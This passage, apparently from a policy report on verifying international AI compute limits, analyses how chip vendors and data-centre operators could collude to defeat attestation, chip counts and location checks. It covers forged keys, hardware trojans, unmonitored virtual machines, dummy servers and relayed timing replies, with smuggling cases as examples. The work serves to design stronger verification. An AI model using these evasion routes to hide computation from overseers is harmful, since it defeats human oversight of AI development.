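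A training limit also depends on the chip's speed, which the vendor states in its specifications. If the stated figure is too low, an auditor who relies on it will underestimate how much computation a cluster could have done. Suppose a vendor states 800 trillion operations per second for a chip that can perform 1,000 trillion. An operator with 10,000 of these chips could then hide a fifth of their capacity, or about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations over 100 days of full use.

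| Point the vendor controls | What a dishonest vendor could do | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Key generation | Keep a copy of a chip's secret numbers | Nothing reliable once the chip has left the factory |
| Certificates | Vouch for a key that belongs to no chip | Whether certificates outnumber chips, if verifiers reject any key missing from a public list |
| Firmware signing | Sign firmware that reports false hashes | Only the open-source layers above it |
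| Published design | Sell a chip that differs from its description | A few chips, by taking them apart |
| Stated performance | Understate the chip's speed | A few chips, by timing them |

Timing a chip is the easiest of these checks, because the verifier can run its own test program. But a vendor could build a chip that stays at the lower speed until it receives a secret signal.

### Keys on one side, machines on the other

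Trask and colleagues acknowledge that a trusted execution environment protects against a dishonest operator or a dishonest vendor, but not against both together. The protection relies on neither party having both the machines, which the operator holds, and the keys, which the vendor may hold.

Suppose a verifier asks a data centre to prove that a server is running approved software. If the operator acts alone and loads other software, the signed report will contain the wrong hash. A vendor acting alone can forge a report with the right hash, but the verifier sends its request to the operator, which has no reason to pass it to a forger. If the two work together, the operator can forward the request to a computer that holds a vendor-certified key, and the verifier receives a false report with a valid signature.

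The forger doesn't need a real chip, as Gloria Z (2026) points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*. Verifiers usually include a fresh random number in their requests so that nobody can reuse an old report, but this doesn't stop someone who can sign new ones.

Trask and colleagues argue that the closed firmware is less worrying because it is identical for every user of the hardware, so an operator can't give one victim a special version. This is a good argument for a customer worried about stolen data, but it doesn't address a vendor that wants to help one operator evade a compute rule. That vendor can leave the standard firmware alone and give the operator a few thousand forged identities.

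Attestation also covers less than a verifier might expect, even when everyone is honest. A report describes one virtual machine, a simulated computer that may share its hardware with others. Gloria Z warns that an operator could start a second, unmonitored one beside it. In a data centre with 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, 1 per cent of the capacity could perform 10²⁴ operations in roughly 100 days. That is the strict threshold in a treaty proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose fellowship supported Gloria Z's work.

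### Vendors that lie, obey or lose control

A forged report looks the same to the verifier whoever is responsible, but the remedy depends on the cause.

A vendor that lies for its own reasons probably wants sales. One proven forgery would threaten those sales by making every report from its chips suspect and giving honest customers a reason to buy elsewhere. Penalties and rules on shared ownership have a reasonable chance of working on such a vendor.

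They are much less likely to work if a government has ordered the vendor to help and promised to protect it. Gloria Z thinks a treaty probably couldn't rely only on vendors headquartered in the same country, because one government might have influence over all of them. Moving production home doesn't remove the separate risk of infiltration by foreign agents. Hicks, a researcher quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors*, says it would be unrealistic to assume that domestic factories have no spies or staff vulnerable to pressure. Vendors also license ready-made blocks of circuitry from other companies, often with little information about how secure the blocks are. An agent at one of those companies could compromise several vendors' chips at once.

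An honest vendor can lose control of its keys to whoever owns the machine. In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers extracted the keys that Intel processors use to sign attestations. Rezabek and colleagues report that the attacks also affected Intel's newer technology for protecting whole virtual machines. An operator with an extracted key can sign false reports without the vendor's help, so preventing collusion between the two no longer guarantees accurate reports.

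Cloud companies use locked cages and cameras to keep rogue employees away from the hardware. Under a compute rule, the party being checked controls those safeguards. In a June 2026 post, Gloria Z still considered key extraction relatively easy for a state in that position. Gloria Z described most of the security flaws as fixable but concluded that existing environments are unacceptably vulnerable for checking a treaty.

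Stolen keys help a cheating operator less than a dishonest vendor would. If the verifier requires a separate identity for every processor, the operator has to steal a key for each one it wants to impersonate. An honest vendor can also revoke a key when it learns of the theft.

### Crypto AG

The best-known example of a vendor serving intelligence agencies is Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to governments. In February 2020, the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF reported that the CIA and the West German intelligence service, the BND, had secretly bought the company in 1970. The reporting drew on the agencies' internal histories of the operation. The agencies rigged the machines, which let them read messages that customers believed were secure.

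More than 120 countries bought from Crypto AG. The BND sold its share in the early 1990s, and the CIA kept control until 2018. Most employees knew nothing about the owners. In 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman, on suspicion of spying and held him for nine months, but he didn't know about the owners either. The publicity led several governments to cancel or suspend their contracts, though Iran soon started buying again.

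The operation lasted almost half a century, which suggests that a conspiracy inside a large company can stay hidden for a long time. It also shows that a vendor's location in a neutral country is weak evidence of who controls it. The Soviet Union and China, which mattered most to the CIA, distrusted the company's Western links and so never became customers. A state that distrustful would be equally unwilling to accept a rival's attestation keys.

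Weaknesses in Crypto AG's machines harmed its customers, so they had strong reason to test the machines and complain about any flaws. In a coalition formed to break a compute rule, the chip vendor's customer is the operator, which benefits from false reports. An operator that discovers a flaw in its chips' reporting may exploit it, so the verifier can't expect the operator to disclose it.

### Hardware trojans and who can insert them

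A hardware trojan is a hidden change to a circuit that makes a chip do something outside its official function. In an AI chip, it might leak the signing key or stop the chip from recording certain jobs. Factory tests mostly check whether a chip does what its designers intended, so they are much less useful for finding out whether it can also do something else.

A good trojan can escape testing because it stays inactive until it receives a rare input. If the trigger is one particular 64-bit number, a tester who tries a billion numbers a second would need about 585 years to try them all.

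*Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the US standards institute NIST, examines who is best placed to insert a trojan into a chip's circuits. The trojan must be inserted during design, integration of blocks from different suppliers, or manufacture. The paper rates the threat at 10 if everyone at those stages colludes, 8 if everyone but the manufacturer does, and 6 if everyone but the designer does. Designers know the circuit well enough to choose a trigger that almost never occurs by accident, whereas a manufacturer has to fit extra parts into a finished layout, where they are easier to find.

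These ratings are relative judgements, so a 10 isn't necessarily twice as dangerous as a 5. The order is still worrying for compute rules, because the AI chip vendor is usually the designer. Collusion between stages increases the risk, since more people can insert more trojans, which raises the chance that at least one survives inspection. Rekhi and colleagues also single out the testing stage, where a trojan can't be inserted but a corrupt tester can let one through.

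### Taking chips apart

A verifier that doesn't trust factory tests can inspect the inside of the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that international inspectors review chip designs and check that a small number of randomly selected chips match them. In this destructive test, technicians strip a chip down layer by layer, photograph the layers with an electron microscope and compare the images with the design file.

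Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested this method in 2023 on chips from four manufacturing generations (90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres). They couldn't add trojans to finished chips, so Moos, who had designed the chips, made small changes to the design files. The other researchers then had to find the mismatches without knowing what or where they were.

Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* reports that 37 of the 40 changes were found. The three misses were subtle changes on the 28-nanometre chip, while every change at 90, 65 and 40 nanometres was detected. The software also raised 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million standard cells, the small blocks that carry out logical operations. Dust was part of the problem, because at 28 nanometres a single speck can hide a row of cells. The researchers expect better results from a clean room and from microscopes built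 for photographing chips.

The result is encouraging for simple chips, but leading AI chips are much larger and several generations beyond 28 nanometres. The false-alarm rate was about one in 3,000 cells. At that rate, a chip with a billion cells, which is plausible for a large AI processor, would produce about 330,000 false alarms, and a real trojan might account for only a few of the flagged cells.

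Sampling adds to the cost. Suppose a vendor has altered 10,000 chips out of a million, all for one operator. An inspector who picks at random from the whole million needs about 300 chips for a 95 per cent chance of including an altered one. Scanning them would destroy $9 million of hardware, assuming a price of $30,000 per chip. If all the chips in the suspected operator's racks are altered, one chip from those racks is enough, provided the scan finds the change. The inspector has to choose the chips from the racks in person, because a dishonest vendor or auditor would supply clean ones.

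### What a scan can't find

Some trojans leave the visible layout unchanged. Manufacturers add small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to silicon to control how it conducts electricity. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2013), in *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans*, showed that an attacker can create a trojan by changing the dopants in existing transistors, without adding any circuitry. An inspector who compared only shapes and wires would find nothing wrong, and would need a method that reveals the doping. At the time, nobody had reported a hardware trojan in actual use, and the paper is not evidence that any vendor has tried this kind.

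Scanning can only reveal differences between a chip and its design file, so it can't detect a trojan that the vendor put in the file, or an innocent design mistake that an operator later learns to exploit. To find either, reviewers have to understand the design, which engineers write in a specialised programming language before software turns it into a layout. Baker and colleagues list checking a scanned layout against that code as an unsolved research problem.

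A vendor that kept copies of its chips' keys could forge their reports without putting a trojan in the hardware, so even a perfect scan of every chip would find nothing wrong.

Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, surveyed countermeasures from design to manufacture and found that no single technique gives enough protection. They recommend combining several, with the strictest checks for the chips where a successful attack would do the most damage. Cankaya and colleagues, citing this work, mention malicious blocks from outside suppliers, dopant changes and swapping one piece of silicon for another inside the package. Software updates can't repair any of these once the chips are installed.

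Ilhan and colleagues also suggest neutral authorities that would verify chips on behalf of several countries. That could overcome the industry's secrecy, but it would create another auditor. Gloria Z similarly argues that letting an auditor visit the production line means everyone else has to trust the auditor instead of the vendor.

### Open designs, split factories and shared keys

Several remedies would reduce the vendor's power, and each deals with a different part of the problem.

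An open design makes it harder for a vendor to hide a trojan in the design file, because anyone can review it, including people who work for the vendor's rivals. Gloria Z points to OpenTitan, Caliptra and Tropic Square, which produce open designs for security hardware, some of it already in commercial products. These components are small and far simpler than an AI processor. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* adds that open designs can still contain flaws, though a larger community may find more of them over time. An open design also makes scanning more useful, because the inspector can compare the chip with a file that other people have examined, but it doesn't show who kept a copy of the keys.

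Split manufacturing makes it harder for a dishonest factory to insert a trojan. One factory makes the transistors and another adds some of the wiring, so neither sees the complete circuit. Rekhi and colleagues discuss a related defence called logic obfuscation, in which designers add extra gates that work properly only with a secret key. Both methods protect the designer from the factory, but they are nearly useless against a vendor that designed the circuit and knows the key.

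A verifier could also require evidence from several vendors. This would work best for tasks that each vendor's hardware can do separately, such as rerunning a sample of the declared work. It would help less with attestation, because a second company's processor can monitor the data going in and out of a GPU but not what happens inside it. The vendors may also share a weakness, since most chip designers own no factories and those that need the most advanced technology depend on the same few manufacturers.

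Keys that several parties generate together offer a more direct answer to the forger. In a common type of signature scheme, private keys can be added together, and so can the matching public keys. If the vendor contributes a secret number a and a foreign verifier contributes b, the chip signs with a + b, and its public key is:

P(a + b) = P(a) + P(b)

Anyone can check that the chip's public key contains both contributions, yet neither party knows the whole private key. The verifier must also require two signatures on every certificate, since otherwise the vendor could certify a new key by itself. With those rules, forging an identity requires all contributors to cooperate, whether there are two or ten, so one honest contributor is enough to prevent it.

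The scheme is still vulnerable because the chip has to hold the finished key to use it, and the vendor designed the chip. A trojan could leak the key, or an operator with physical access could extract it. Joint keys therefore add little security without an open design and good physical protection.

Another option is a physically unclonable function, a circuit that derives its key from tiny random differences between chips. Nobody has to program the key, so Gloria Z sees this as a possible way to avoid trusting the vendor to generate it. Somebody still has to record which keys came from real chips, and if the vendor does this alone, it can add keys it generated on an ordinary computer.

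### Whether rivals can share a trusted chip

Supporters of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, think rivals could eventually trust the same hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), a report for the British research agency ARIA, describes a "guarantee processor" that would accompany each AI chip. It would report, in a verifiable form, what the chip had done and what it would be able to do in future. Rivals could then agree to limits on training that are enforced automatically, without either side receiving the other's data.

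*FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* recognises that rivals would never trust such a device on a single vendor's word. It calls for fully open-source mechanisms that anyone can audit and that resist tampering, even by states. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the US think tank IFP, recommends a publicly backed, open research programme on the wider technology. It argues that better verification would also let companies export AI chips more widely while keeping control over how customers use them.

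Cankaya takes the opposite approach in his working draft, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, which states that "there is no need for mutually trusted chips". In his design, each side relies on its own components. The system could use existing AI hardware and, in principle, parts already on sale. *If you can't trust then verify*, another author's explanation of the scheme, calls mutually trusted silicon "(likely) a non-starter" because each side would expect the other's spies to have tampered with it.

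The case for Cankaya's approach is strongest in the near term. A FlexHEG that satisfied two rival states would need an open design, a factory both could inspect, keys neither could copy and a casing that resists tampering by the operator. If any one of these failed, its reports could be worthless. Customers' demand for privacy gives companies a commercial reason to work on some of these problems, but Gloria Z expects them to gain little from protecting their chips against hostile governments, so someone else would have to pay for that work.

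Giving up on trusted chips altogether would also have a drawback. Baker and colleagues think that features inside AI chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any method, because they are closest to the computation. Verifiers using equipment outside the chip have to infer what happened from traffic or power use, and this works only if guards and inspectors can rule out other connections. Cankaya and colleagues accept that transparent designs and supply chains could add a layer of defence, but they object to making the whole system depend on them.

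Harack and colleagues take a position between the two. They propose special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have checked. They think verifying rules on data-centre AI could be possible within a few years if governments made a serious effort.

Special-purpose hardware that only hashes data or compares numbers doesn't need the most advanced technology, so a factory could make it at 40 nanometres or above, where the Bochum researchers found every change. The design would be short enough for both sides to read in full, and inspectors could afford to destroy hundreds of samples. Dopant changes and copied keys would remain a risk, but this is the kind of chip that two rivals are most likely to accept. It would have to monitor the AI processors from outside, because the vendor would still control what those processors report about themselves.

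## Counting chips when seller and buyer act together

Even a monitoring chip that two rivals both accept can only monitor processors the verifier knows about, so the verifier also needs a count of the operator's chips. Normally, the verifier gets that count by comparing the seller's records with the buyer's. If a vendor reports shipping 10,000 chips and the operator declares 8,000, the verifier knows to look for the other 2,000. An operator that cheats alone can't change the vendor's records to match its own.

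If the seller and buyer agree to lie, their records will match. They could leave 2,000 chips out of both sets of records, but the seller would then have to hide part of its output and income. It is easier to record the sale accurately and lie about where the chips went afterwards, because the invoices and payments are genuine. A company that designs its own chips and runs them in its own data centres doesn't make a sale, so the verifier has only one company's records to check.

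Two recent US cases involve real sales with disputed destinations. Neither is over, and many of the claims are still allegations.

### Dummy servers in a rented warehouse

Super Micro Computer is a US company that builds servers with Nvidia chips. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged Wally Liaw, its co-founder; Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, a broker, with conspiring to send such servers to China without a licence. The allegations appear in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*.

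Prosecutors say that Liaw and Chang had executives at a Southeast Asian company order the servers in its own name. Super Micro delivered them to that company, which had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. Super Micro's compliance staff received false documents that listed the buyer as the final user. The buyer purchased about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

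According to the indictment, the defendants set out thousands of dummy servers, which were non-working copies of the real ones, to prepare for inspections by Super Micro's compliance team. They used some for a company audit in August 2025 and later staged some of the same dummies for a US Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers before that second inspection. Prosecutors call this an attempt to pass the federal inspection but don't claim that it succeeded.

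Anyone can copy the boxes and stickers that an inspector counts and reads. It would be better to pick servers at random, switch them on and have each chip sign a fresh random number, which a dummy can't do. If half the servers were dummies, ten random picks would all be genuine only about once in a thousand inspections. This test relies on the chip vendor's keys, but nobody has charged Nvidia in this case, so its keys would probably have been trustworthy enough.

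The alleged coalition was also smaller than two companies, because the seller's side consisted of a few insiders who had to deceive their colleagues. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant and says that its current senior leaders didn't know about the scheme. Sun's plea is strong evidence about his own part, but it doesn't prove the case against Liaw.

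Super Micro had reasons to keep the customer. The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) attributes 5% of Super Micro's revenue from 2024 to 2025 to the alleged front company. Before the charges, the Commerce Department asked Nvidia how its chips had reached China, and Nvidia asked distributors including Super Micro and Dell to spot-check their customers in Southeast Asia, according to Business Reporter's *US asks Nvidia to investigate how its chips ended up in China*. Wccftech adds that Nvidia was particularly concerned about forged server serial numbers. The Commerce Department was therefore relying on Nvidia, which was relying on a server vendor whose co-founder now faces trial.

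### Nvidia's checks on Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, a cloud company in Singapore, became Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia. According to Tom's Hardware, it was formerly 7Road International, a Chinese gaming company with ties to the state. Nvidia looked into Megaspeed's ownership and concluded that its owner was based outside China and had no Chinese shareholders, according to World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, a repost of an October 2025 *New York Times* investigation.

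US authorities have spent two years investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China. Megaspeed says it follows all applicable laws. Hindustan Times' *Indonesian police raided Megaspeed's local unit in early 2026 at US request* (2026) notes that no public finding has established a violation.

The case is useful because several parties counted the same chips and some of their figures are public. The customs totals and the results of Nvidia's visits come from MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that reported Bloomberg's December 2025 findings. *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes the police search, citing an unnamed Indonesian official.

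| Record | Kept by | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| Imports from 2023 to November 2025 | Malaysian and Indonesian customs | 136,000 GPUs, more than half of them Blackwells |
| Visits to data centres | Nvidia | A few thousand Blackwells |
| Visits to warehouses | Nvidia | No published total |
| Search of one site in early 2026 | Indonesian police | Unused racks and no GPUs |

Blackwell is a generation of Nvidia chips that the US doesn't allow China to buy. More than half of the 136,000 GPUs is at least 68,000, so roughly 60,000 Blackwells or more should have been in warehouses or somewhere else that Nvidia's data-centre count didn't cover. The whole purchase cost $4.6 billion, or about $34,000 per GPU, which suggests around $2 billion of hardware was still in boxes.

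The reason could be innocent, since chips sometimes arrive before a building is ready. But a cloud company earns nothing from a chip in storage, and most of the Blackwells had arrived more than six months earlier. An Nvidia official said the company had inspected the warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China. A verifier would also need to know whether the number in storage matched the number missing from the data centres, which the official declined to say.

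Nvidia was more definite in public. After a visit in October 2025, its spokesman said employees had found no evidence of diversion and that Megaspeed was running "a small commercial cloud". In mid-November the company said its visits had confirmed that the GPUs "are where they are supposed to be", according to Crypto News Navigator. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, later said the company had "counted every one", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. The phrase "a small commercial cloud" fits a few thousand chips much better than 136,000. If Nvidia did count every chip, it could settle much of the argument by publishing how many it shipped and how many it saw running and in storage.

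Huang's testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 made these assurances harder to interpret. He said Nvidia's general counsel had put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in June 2025, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. Nvidia had therefore stopped selling to Megaspeed months before publicly vouching for the company. Huang testified that he learned of the listing later, though he couldn't recall when, and that Nvidia's investigations at the time had not led it to believe Megaspeed diverted chips. The listing may have been only a precaution, and it may not have stopped deliveries. Customs recorded another batch of Blackwells in November 2025, perhaps from server makers filling older orders.

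Commerce investigators made their own check, asking Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025 and inspecting a Megaspeed site with Singaporean authorities in June, according to Hindustan Times' *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation*. A Commerce official said Nvidia contacted the investigators directly in August and asked to meet one of them, saying that Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, had told the company it could. House Democrats opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the department had let Nvidia interfere. BIS says it conducts all enforcement "strictly by the book", and Nvidia says it consults officials to answer questions and ask for guidance.

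Some contact was unavoidable because the investigators needed Nvidia's records. A regulator has to deal with a vendor that is its main source of evidence, but it can keep a record of every meeting. It can also keep the vendor out of decisions about where to inspect, since a vendor that knows the next site could warn its customer.

Jensen Huang also had a conflict of interest. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) refers to his undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. He said he never gave her confidential information, according to Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026). Some press reports call her Megaspeed's chief executive and others its managing director, while the transcript's introduction uses only "executive". Megaspeed says she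 left on 30 August 2025. Singapore barred her from the country for giving investigators inaccurate information about her role, as The Korea Times' *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* (2026) reports.

The conflict gives a verifier a reason to put less weight on Nvidia's assurances about Megaspeed, beyond the more ordinary one that Megaspeed was a very large customer, but it isn't evidence that anyone falsified a count. In a June 2026 letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Nvidia's board whether it had used external auditors to evaluate the company's export compliance (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

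Vendor checks still have some value. Tom's Hardware, relaying the *Financial Times*, reports that Nvidia cut its list of authorised customers in Asia by more than half after visiting data centres, verifying contracts and interviewing users. A vendor can probably find shell companies faster than a government. The verifier should use the vendor's shipping list to learn how many chips to expect, then send its own people to count them.

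Even an accurate count goes out of date once chips are moved. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relays a claim from unnamed sources that smugglers installed chips in data centres outside China, waited for them to pass inspection, then dismantled them and shipped them to China. Inspectors who returned would have found the racks gone, but the chips would already have been in use elsewhere.

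Serial numbers can help trace chips that turn up in the wrong place. In November 2026 the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte traced a rack of 72 Blackwells in Shanghai to a customer in Malaysia, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). Gigabyte had obtained export permits and a signed promise not to resell to restricted destinations. It could identify the original buyer from its records only after somebody had found the rack, and it hasn't named the buyer publicly. Financing documents linked the rack to a Shanghai site associated with a former Megaspeed executive. Even if the rack came from Megaspeed, 72 chips would explain only about 0.1 per cent of the gap in the table.

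### Locating a chip by timing its reply

Instead of sending people to count chips, a verifier could ask the chips to show roughly where they are. The method works as follows:

1. A reference server at a known location sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends back the signature.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature.

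No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The signal has to go both ways, so if the reply takes t milliseconds, the chip's distance in kilometres is at most:

d ≤ 150t

Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore. A chip in Shanghai therefore needs at least 25 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, however good its connection. If the reply arrives in 2 milliseconds, the chip is within 300 kilometres of the server, which is consistent with a data centre just across the border in Malaysia.

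An operator can delay a reply but can't speed it up beyond this limit, so a fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply may just mean the network is busy, so the server should try many times and use the fastest reply. Several servers can narrow down the location, but they have to be close to the chip. Hanoi is about 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a server there can rule out China only if the reply arrives within about a millisecond, including the time the chip takes to sign.

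A dishonest vendor can help an operator hide a chip's location by overstating how long the chip takes to sign. Suppose a vendor says that its chips need 5 milliseconds to sign, and the verifier subtracts this from each measurement. If the chips really need only 1 millisecond, the signal has 4 extra milliseconds to travel, enough for the operator to place the chip 600 kilometres further away undetected. Subtracting nothing is safer but gives a less precise result.

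The result also depends on who has a copy of the chip's key. If only the chip has it, a relay in Malaysia doesn't help the operator, because the random number still has to travel to Shanghai and back. If the vendor kept a copy, or the operator extracted one, an ordinary computer in Malaysia can answer in the chip's place.

Whoever runs the reference servers can cheat without any keys, either by listing a server in Shanghai as being in Singapore or by altering the recorded times. A verifier should therefore run at least one server in a building it controls, such as an embassy. As long as the keys are safe, one honestly run server near the declared site is enough to reveal a false location, even if all the others are run dishonestly, because a chip in Shanghai can't reply quickly to a server in Singapore.

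A vendor that receives the replies could discard the suspicious ones, so the verifier needs the raw signatures and times, plus a list of chips that didn't respond. If 2 per cent of 100,000 chips are switched off for legitimate reasons, a coalition can hide up to 2,000 more by claiming they are under repair, unless inspectors visit a sample of the unresponsive chips. Chips stored in a warehouse can't respond, so a timing check would not have settled the question about Megaspeed's stored hardware.

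A timing check also can't detect remote use, because a chip in Malaysia gives the same reply whoever is renting it.

### Nvidia's own fleet software

Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia is making compulsory for foreign neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out AI chips), isn't a full timing check of this kind. Nvidia's location estimates use network and system configuration data rather than GPS, according to Location Business News' *Nvidia Introduces Opt-In Software to Track and Manage AI GPU Fleets*. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia has developed location software that also uses network delays. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia has announced neither a start date for the requirement nor an exact method for verifying locations during government audits.

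The operator installs the reporting agent on its own servers with full administrator rights, as NVIDIA's *RPM Installation* describes. NVIDIA has published the agent's code, so outsiders can see what it is supposed to collect, but the published code doesn't prove that an operator is running an unaltered copy. Attestation covers only Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips. Older Hopper chips, including the H100, can use the software only without attestation, so an operator could send false data about them without forging a signature.

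The US government would use the location data in its audits, but before the new requirement, Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia didn't automatically receive location data from every customer using the software. The software protects reasonably well against a careless customer, and it makes simple smuggling riskier because a chip that stops reporting looks suspicious. It offers very little protection against an operator and a vendor that collude, because together they control the agent, the keys and the service that receives the reports.

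### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act could replace these voluntary arrangements with a legal duty, but the Commerce Department would decide how strict the check is. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its version 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). That version did not require location tracking or a remote off-switch. Companies' existing security practices could count as a chip security mechanism, and the Commerce Secretary could waive some requirements if they would harm US competitiveness.

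Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company assurances and timed location signals among the options. If the seller and buyer collude, their assurances are worthless. The reliability of inspections then depends on who sends the inspectors, and the reliability of location signals depends on who controls the keys and servers.

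Rehman points out that one option is enough and that the Commerce Department would choose it. The committee text gave the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, using techniques feasible on the day the act became law. Under that wording, the industry benefits from describing stronger techniques as unready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says that Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm his account.

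The act was still not law by early December 2026. Eastland reported that the act had changed little in the final negotiations over the defence bill, so the committee version is probably a fair guide to its contents. The Commerce Department could make the requirement much stronger without new legislation by choosing timed signals, running the reference servers itself and sending its own inspectors to chips that don't respond.

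### A third record from the factories

Customs records were valuable in the Megaspeed case because neither Nvidia nor Megaspeed kept them. But customs officers largely rely on what importers and exporters declare. Singapore suspects that servers declared as going to Malaysia ended up elsewhere. Malaysia has required a permit for re-exporting high-performance US AI chips since July 2025, but it still had no list of Nvidia's Malaysian buyers in November 2026, when its trade minister was urging the company to disclose them.

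A verifier can get another record from the vendor's suppliers. Nvidia designs its chips but doesn't manufacture them. A foundry makes the silicon pieces, called dies, memory companies make stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and a packaging plant joins them into a finished chip. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging used for leading AI chips, while only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the memory. With so few suppliers, a verifier could realistically collect figures from all of them.

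Suppose that each chip contains two dies and eight memory stacks. The figures for one year might look like this (all are invented):

| Record | Reported quantity | Chips it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry | 2,100,000 working dies | Up to 1,050,000 |
| Memory makers | 8,320,000 stacks | Up to 1,040,000 |
| Packaging plant | Finished chips delivered to the vendor | 1,000,000 |
| Vendor | 930,000 sold and 20,000 added to stock | 950,000 |

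The vendor received 1,000,000 chips and can account for 950,000, so 50,000 are missing. This gap would appear even if every customer declared exactly the chips the vendor says it sold them.

The vendor might persuade the packaging plant to join the coalition and report only 950,000 chips. The plant would then have to explain what happened to the memory for 90,000 chips. In the honest figures, memory for 40,000 chips, about 4 per cent, was wasted or stayed in stock. The false figure raises this to nearly 9 per cent, and an inspector can ask to see the scrap. The coalition could remove the discrepancy completely only if the foundry and the memory makers also joined.

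Small gaps are harder to interpret. If errors in counting scrap and stock come to 1 per cent of production, 10,000 chips can disappear without attracting attention. At 10¹⁵ operations per second each, they could perform about 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days of full use, close to the 10²⁶ threshold in the former US reporting rule. Records of individual chips would work better than totals, because an inspector could look for the particular chips that never reached a declared data centre.

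A factory count alone would not have exposed the scheme alleged in the Super Micro case, because the vendors recorded those sales. The verifier would know how many chips were made but would still have to find them. Every chip should be accounted for as installed at a declared site, in storage or destroyed, and someone outside the coalition has to check each of those claims.

Chips sold before the accounting begins are a further problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite research by Epoch AI, an institute that tracks the industry, which linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. The remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Better factory records can't show where those chips are now, so finding them is a job for intelligence agencies and informants.

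### When one state controls the whole chain

Nvidia's main suppliers are in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, so a government that wanted to falsify all the records in the example would need help from companies in at least one other country. This makes factory accounting fairly strong for Nvidia's chips, though a Chinese verifier might worry that the three governments would cooperate against it.

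Reconciling records offers no protection if one state controls the foundry, the memory maker, the packaging plant, the vendor and the operator, because the state can reduce every figure by the same proportion. If all five understate their output by 10 per cent, the ratios between dies, memory and finished chips stay the same, and reconciliation shows no gap.

A foreign verifier could also look further up the supply chain, at the machines that make the chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used for the most advanced ones. The verifier could use ASML's sales records to work out the maximum number of wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut, that a plant could process. If a plant can process 20,000 wafers a month and each yields 60 usable dies, it can't make more than 1.2 million dies a month. But if it declares 800,000 AI dies,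 it may have used the remaining capacity for phone processors or left it idle, so someone has to be inside the plant to find out how much capacity went into AI chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten think that no one can yet make frontier AI chips in secret, because the factories are too large and complex to hide. They also argue that states could halt production at any factory that inspectors can't track. Their analysis covers only technical feasibility, not sovereignty. A state that owns the entire supply chain would have to let foreign inspectors into its factories or close them, and it may refuse to do either.

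## What nuclear inspection shows about states that conceal

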